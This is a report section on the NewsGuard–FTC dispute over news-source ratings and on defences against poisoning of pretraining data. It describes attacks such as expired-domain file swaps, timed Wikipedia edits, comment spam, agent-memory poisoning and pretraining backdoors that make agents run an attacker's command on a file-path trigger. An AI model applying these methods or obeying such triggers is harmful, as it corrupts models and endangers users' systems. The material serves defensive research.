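In the United States, a dispute over companies that rate news sources has reached the courts. It concerns advertising, but the same ratings could be used to weight pretraining data. Many advertisers have used NewsGuard's scores to keep their ads off low-scoring sites. Republican officials accuse the company of helping to organise boycotts of conservative media. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same published, apolitical criteria to every outlet, and that outlets on the left have also complained about their scores.

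U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* describes most of the events below. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, communications and ratings going back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. The FTC also approved a merger between two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on terms that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard.

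NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was punishing it for its journalism. Its complaint, NewsGuard (2026), quotes a Supreme Court opinion that it is not the government's job to decide the right balance of private expression. In March the FTC refused to withdraw its demand. According to Columbia Gorge News, the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, cast the only vote because the other commissioner had stepped aside.

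In April the FTC and a group of states settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The FTC (2026) presented the case as ending collusion among the largest agencies. The settlement bars the companies from directing clients' spending according to views on the truthfulness of news or on journalistic standards, unless a client explicitly asks. Techdirt's *Oh Look, The MAGA FTC Built The Censorship Industrial Complex* (2026), a hostile commentary, points out that this also covers the Global Disinformation Index. The Index therefore has a stake in the dispute, as well as in the exclusion lists that its report on data voids recommends.

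The FTC then dropped its demand for records because the settlement had given the agency what it wanted. The Washington Times (2026) reported this as the end of the investigation, but NewsGuard said the settlement made the harm worse by cutting it off from more customers. A federal judge refused to suspend the FTC's measures because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, arguing in its brief that the financial burden restricts its speech (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). On 6 October 2026 the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about that harm (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The appeal was still open after the hearing.

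Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, had also received a similar demand from the FTC, but another judge blocked it as retaliation for protected speech. The FTC appealed, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Advertising agencies that agree to avoid certain outlets could break competition law even if every rating were accurate. A rater also has a right to publish its opinions, including biased ones. Neither point establishes whether NewsGuard's scores are fair.

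The settlements don't apply to AI developers, who remain free to use ratings in training but may be reluctant to. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy about the accuracy of AI answers. Masnick (2026), in *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke*, argues that the agency could use the policy to punish answers the government dislikes. Masnick firmly opposes the FTC's chairman, and the policy's effect will depend on its final wording. A developer that fears a case under the policy has a reason to keep its source weights secret, even from the publishers they affect.

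## Making source weights harder to exploit

Developers can make source weights harder to attack by checking text before it enters the corpus, limiting what any one source contributes, or looking for damage in the trained model. Most of these measures also put some burden on honest sources, and researchers have tested few of them on pretraining data.

### Hashes and snapshot timing

Cryptographic hashes are a simple fix for split-view poisoning, in which an expired domain's new owner swaps the files a dataset points to. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The user's software recomputes the hash after downloading and discards any file that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues suggested this to the maintainers of the datasets they had studied, and six datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with hashes. The team also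 added an optional check to the most popular download tool, since hashes only help if software checks them. Two older datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

Files on honest sites change too. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Requiring an exact match would discard 62% of the surviving images, some for changes as harmless as resizing. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to pass it.

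Hashes also don't protect against text that was already false when the maintainer saved it, such as a Wikipedia edit made just before a snapshot. For that attack, Carlini and colleagues propose copying articles in random order. Volunteers on the English Wikipedia take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if the copying were spread over 24 hours, a bad edit would be live when its article was copied only about 10% of the time (2.5/24). This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

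The other proposal is to hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The team estimates that extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Using a snapshot that is a day older hardly matters for pretraining. Both estimates come from records of past edits, not a trial. Both proposals would help least on articles with little activity and in languages with few volunteers.

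### Text that visitors add

A stranger's comment gets the same weight as the page it appears on, so an attacker can exploit the weights by commenting on highly weighted pages. Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline that would weaken this attack, but they haven't tested any of them.

The most direct defence is to identify reader comments during text extraction, then remove them or filter them separately. This would lose readers' corrections and expert discussion along with the spam. It also needs an exception for forums, where visitors write everything, so an attacker could post on a forum the developer wants to keep, such as Reddit.

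Provenance-aware filtering would flag or downweight pages that let people post without an account, which made up about 23% of the pages with comments in the team's sample. The owner's article would lose weight too unless the developer separates it from the comments. This would probably hurt small blogs more than newspapers that require a login.

A penalty like this can be too small to work, as an experiment on a different kind of system shows. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) studied an AI agent's memory, which stores notes and retrieves those that best match a question. Adding false notes equal to 1.2% of the memory cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. The system ranked notes by their similarity to the question and added a bonus for notes from trusted channels. The default bonus made no detectable difference, because false notes worded like the question gained more from similarity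 than trusted notes gained from the bonus.

A larger bonus raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted notes were harmless. But when the correct answers came through untrusted channels, the system retrieved none of them across 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. A corpus builder who downweights every page with an open comment form could have the same problem on subjects that only small blogs cover. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the space each channel can fill instead of penalising its score, but hasn't built this.

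Graf and colleagues' third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added visitor text as riskier. About half of the addresses in a Common Crawl snapshot are new, so those pages have no earlier copy to compare. A patient attacker could also post a comment and wait until it was no longer new. The developer might do better to leave out new comments until a later crawl shows that moderators have kept them.

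Changing website software may work better. WordPress runs 79% of the pages in the sample that accept comments without an account, so a stricter default setting there could close more pages to attackers than one developer's filter could.

### Rewriting the text

Paraphrasing web text with a language model also removes some hostile text. In their full test, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite pages containing four kinds of attack, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

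| Inserted text | What the team looked for afterwards | Share of documents where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | Repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better | Claim | 65.3% |

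Paraphrasing should therefore stop many backdoors that depend on a rare trigger, but it is a poor defence against false claims. If true and false claims survive paraphrasing at about the same rate, the truth's share in the toy model barely changes. Paraphrasing also removes honest publishers' exact wording, and the rewriting model can introduce errors.

### Domains that change hands

A developer could reset a domain's weight to that of a new site whenever the registration lapses and someone else takes it over. The reset should cover only pages crawled after the change, so that a defunct newspaper's archive keeps its weight.

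Registration records would show many lapses, but they would miss private sales and newspapers that rent out sections of their sites. An honest buyer who revives a local paper would have to rebuild its reputation. No study appears to have tested this rule on a training corpus, but a test would be fairly easy because Carlini and colleagues have already shown how to find expired domains in a dataset.

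### What a cap costs an attacker

A cap limits how much any one source can contribute. Suppose an attack needs n weighted documents, where a document counts twice if the model trains on it twice, and the cap limits each source to k. The attacker then has to control at least n/k sources.

This example uses n = 250, the number of documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The prices in this table are invented for illustration: $2,000 to capture a well-rated source and $10 to register a new domain.

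| Cap per source (k) | Sources needed | Cost using rated sources | Cost using new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | $10,000 | $50 |
| 5 | 50 | $100,000 | $500 |

The stricter cap makes either route ten times as expensive, but the cost is still only $500. The bound counts sources rather than owners, so it gives little protection when one owner can create many sources. Under the stricter cap, the Pravda network's roughly 182 domains could still supply about 910 documents. The Sybil-resistance theorem implies that the pattern of links alone can't show which sites are fake.

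A developer could give new domains a much smaller allowance. If the sampler kept only one document from every ten new domains, the attacker would need 2,500 domains, which would cost $25,000. Legitimate new sites would get the same tiny allowance. Tightening the cap on rated sources achieves little while new domains remain cheap, because the attacker will choose the cheaper route.

Copying also breaks the bound. If nine other sites reprint everything a captured news agency publishes, one capture supplies 10k documents. Under the stricter cap, the attacker then needs to capture only five sources instead of 50. Deduplicating the whole corpus would merge exact copies, but a language model can easily reword them.

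The cap also has to limit a source's weight multiplied by its number of documents, since a heavily weighted source can have the same influence with fewer pages. But applying a cap of 50 documents per source to the whole corpus would be far too strict, since it would keep only 50 Wikipedia articles. Even a cap of 100 per domain would remove documents from the few large domains that hold most of the DCLM corpus's documents.

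Applying the cap to each narrow subject would make more sense. A newspaper could then contribute thousands of articles but only 50 about one village. This cap would protect better against false beliefs than against backdoors, because an attacker can scatter a trigger phrase across many subjects. It would also limit the one newspaper that covers the village properly.

Nobody knows the right n for a false belief. Zhang and colleagues used about 1 million hostile tokens for each pair of products or facts in their belief experiment, while the 250 gibberish documents contained 420,000 tokens. Far fewer tokens might be enough in a data void. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing caps than for choosing one.

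### Independent corroboration

A developer could also give a claim full weight only if several independent sources make it. For images, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. For text, software would first have to extract comparable claims, as Google's Knowledge-Based Trust did.

A developer could give more weight to claims that several independent sources report. An attacker would then gain less by capturing a single trusted source, but the method would penalise exclusive reporting. The developer would also need to recognise when sources have copied each other, which is hard at web scale.

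Attackers can manufacture corroboration too. Karunanidhi cites work by Louck showing that an attacker can disguise a claim's origin by getting a trusted tool to repeat it or an AI agent to summarise it. Louck proves that such disguises can defeat any defence based only on a claim's content or the record of how it was derived. Similarly, if a Wikipedia editor relied on a Pravda article, a corpus builder might count Wikipedia as a second source. Corroboration remains untested as a way to weight pretraining text.

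### Finding poison in the data

Ordinary quality filters can miss deliberate sabotage. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that opponents of AI already use against crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers faulty text and code that looks normal. Of its code samples, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filter for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code.

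Another kind of tool, a crawler tarpit, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of tarpit text passed filtering at first, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised this to 91.9%. Common Crawl holds 564 documents from three sites running such tools, and one tarpit page reached FineWeb. These numbers are small, but they show that filters also let through deliberately bad text outside the laboratory.

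Purpose-built detectors also perform poorly on fluent text. In the agent memory that Karunanidhi studied, a screening system caught 83% of hidden instructions in web content but none of 360 false statements. Without outside knowledge, software usually can't distinguish a false sentence from a true one. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests of three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on fine-tuning data, in which most configurations found no poisoned examples.

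Attackers also don't need conspicuous text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compared two ways of making models run an attacker's command when a request contained a certain kind of file path. One used imitation chats that demonstrated this behaviour, and the other used ordinary prose that stated the rule, such as a note about a software update. The prose is harder to filter, and it was also much more effective in the largest model. After all later training, that model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts if it had learned from the prose, but for only 3.2% if it had learned from the chats.

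A filter has to catch nearly all hostile documents because a small number is enough to poison a model. In the gibberish experiments, 100 were too few. To let only 100 through, a filter has to catch 90% of the hostile documents if 1,000 reach it, and 99% if 10,000 do.

A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 38.8 billion pages left after Dolma 3's first filters would delete almost 39 million legitimate pages to find a few hundred malicious ones. Real detectors can have much higher false-positive rates. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for images with captions that removed 5% to 10% of the data in clean single-source datasets and 20% of a clean mixture, which a web corpus resembles more closely.

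Methods that measure how an example affects a model look more promising. *GradSentry* (2026) separates poisoned from clean fine-tuning examples by the gradient each one produces, but leaves open whether this would work in pretraining. Calculating a separate gradient for every document in a corpus of trillions of tokens would take a great deal of compute.

Other methods trace a model's bad behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test in which one such method identified those examples with nearly 100% precision. However, 5% of the test's 5,000 examples were poisoned, a far higher share than a web attacker would need. These methods also can't be used until someone notices the bad behaviour.

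### Scanning the finished model

A developer can also look for a backdoor after training. Microsoft's scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then searches them for repeated strings that might be triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion parameters.

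Scanners like this look for a trigger, which a false belief doesn't have. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of a publicly released scanner on 18 models whose bad behaviour was set off by a type of task rather than a particular string. The scanner elicited the behaviour but found no trigger in any of the models. A model that has learned a false account of a battle would probably pass such a scan too.

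Companies can also restrict what a model can do. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking an agent's commands before they run, which works regardless of what triggers the backdoor. This protects a user's computer, but it doesn't keep the user from believing a false answer.

### Training methods with proven bounds

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split the fine-tuning data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. In the worst case, a hostile example controls the vote of the one model that learned from it, but it can't affect the others. Moving a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If these answers have V₁ and V₂ votes, m hostile examples can't change the result as long as

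V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2m + 1

A lead of 400 votes to 100 is therefore safe against 149 hostile examples.

They tested the method on 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing which tool to use, divided among 500 models. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to force a wrong choice. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. On one processor, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay. In a separate test with 20 models and a practical attack, voting cut the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

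The guarantee doesn't cover pretraining. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so poison in its corpus could affect every vote. To extend the guarantee, a developer would have to pretrain 500 models on separate data. Splitting Dolma 3's mix of nearly 6 trillion tokens would give each model about 12 billion, enough to train only 600 million parameters by the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

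If all of a source's documents went to the same model, an attacker who captured that source could corrupt only that model's vote, no matter how much the source published or how high its weight was. This would protect better than a cap, but an attacker could weaken either defense by registering cheap new domains. Nobody seems to have tried assigning sources to models this way in pretraining.

*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a different bound, for a method that adjusts a finished model using people's preferences. The number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, the attacker must control ten times as many preferences, which is a smaller share of the total.

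### Secret or public weights

Developers also have to decide whether to publish their trusted seeds and weights. Open corpora show the risk, since anyone can download the filters behind DCLM and Dolma 3 and revise a page until it passes. The tarpit result suggests that knowing one rule can help a great deal, because a full stop made most of the difference. Graf and colleagues gained almost nothing by revising comments, but a publisher who controls the whole page can change more.

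Keeping the cap and the weights secret also makes an attack harder to plan. An attacker who doesn't know the cap can't tell how many sources to capture, and one who doesn't know the weights may pay for a domain that has little influence. But secrecy offers limited protection, because anyone can guess that Reuters has a good rating, and attackers can check Common Crawl's public archive to see which of their pages it saved.

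The case for publishing source weights rests on errors that outsiders have already found in public data and filters. Researchers could trace Chinese state text in CulturaX, find the tarpit page in FineWeb, and measure the DCLM filter's preference for non-English hosts because these corpora and filters are public. With a closed corpus, they mostly have to infer its contents from the text the model can reproduce. If the weights are secret, a publisher can't challenge a low one, and readers can't tell whether a government has influenced the list.

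Carlini and colleagues recommend public logs of each dataset's addresses and hashes, so that everyone can confirm they received the same data. A developer could do something similar with source weights by publishing a hash of them before training and the weights themselves afterwards. Outsiders could then check that nobody had altered the weights, and attackers would learn them too late to use them against that model. Attackers could still use them against the next model if the weights hardly changed.

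Ratings and the reasons for them seem worth publishing immediately, because publishers need them to correct mistakes. There is more reason to delay releasing the exact caps and detection thresholds. No study appears to have measured how much secrecy slows attacks on training data, but outsiders have already used open corpora to find specific problems that developers can fix.
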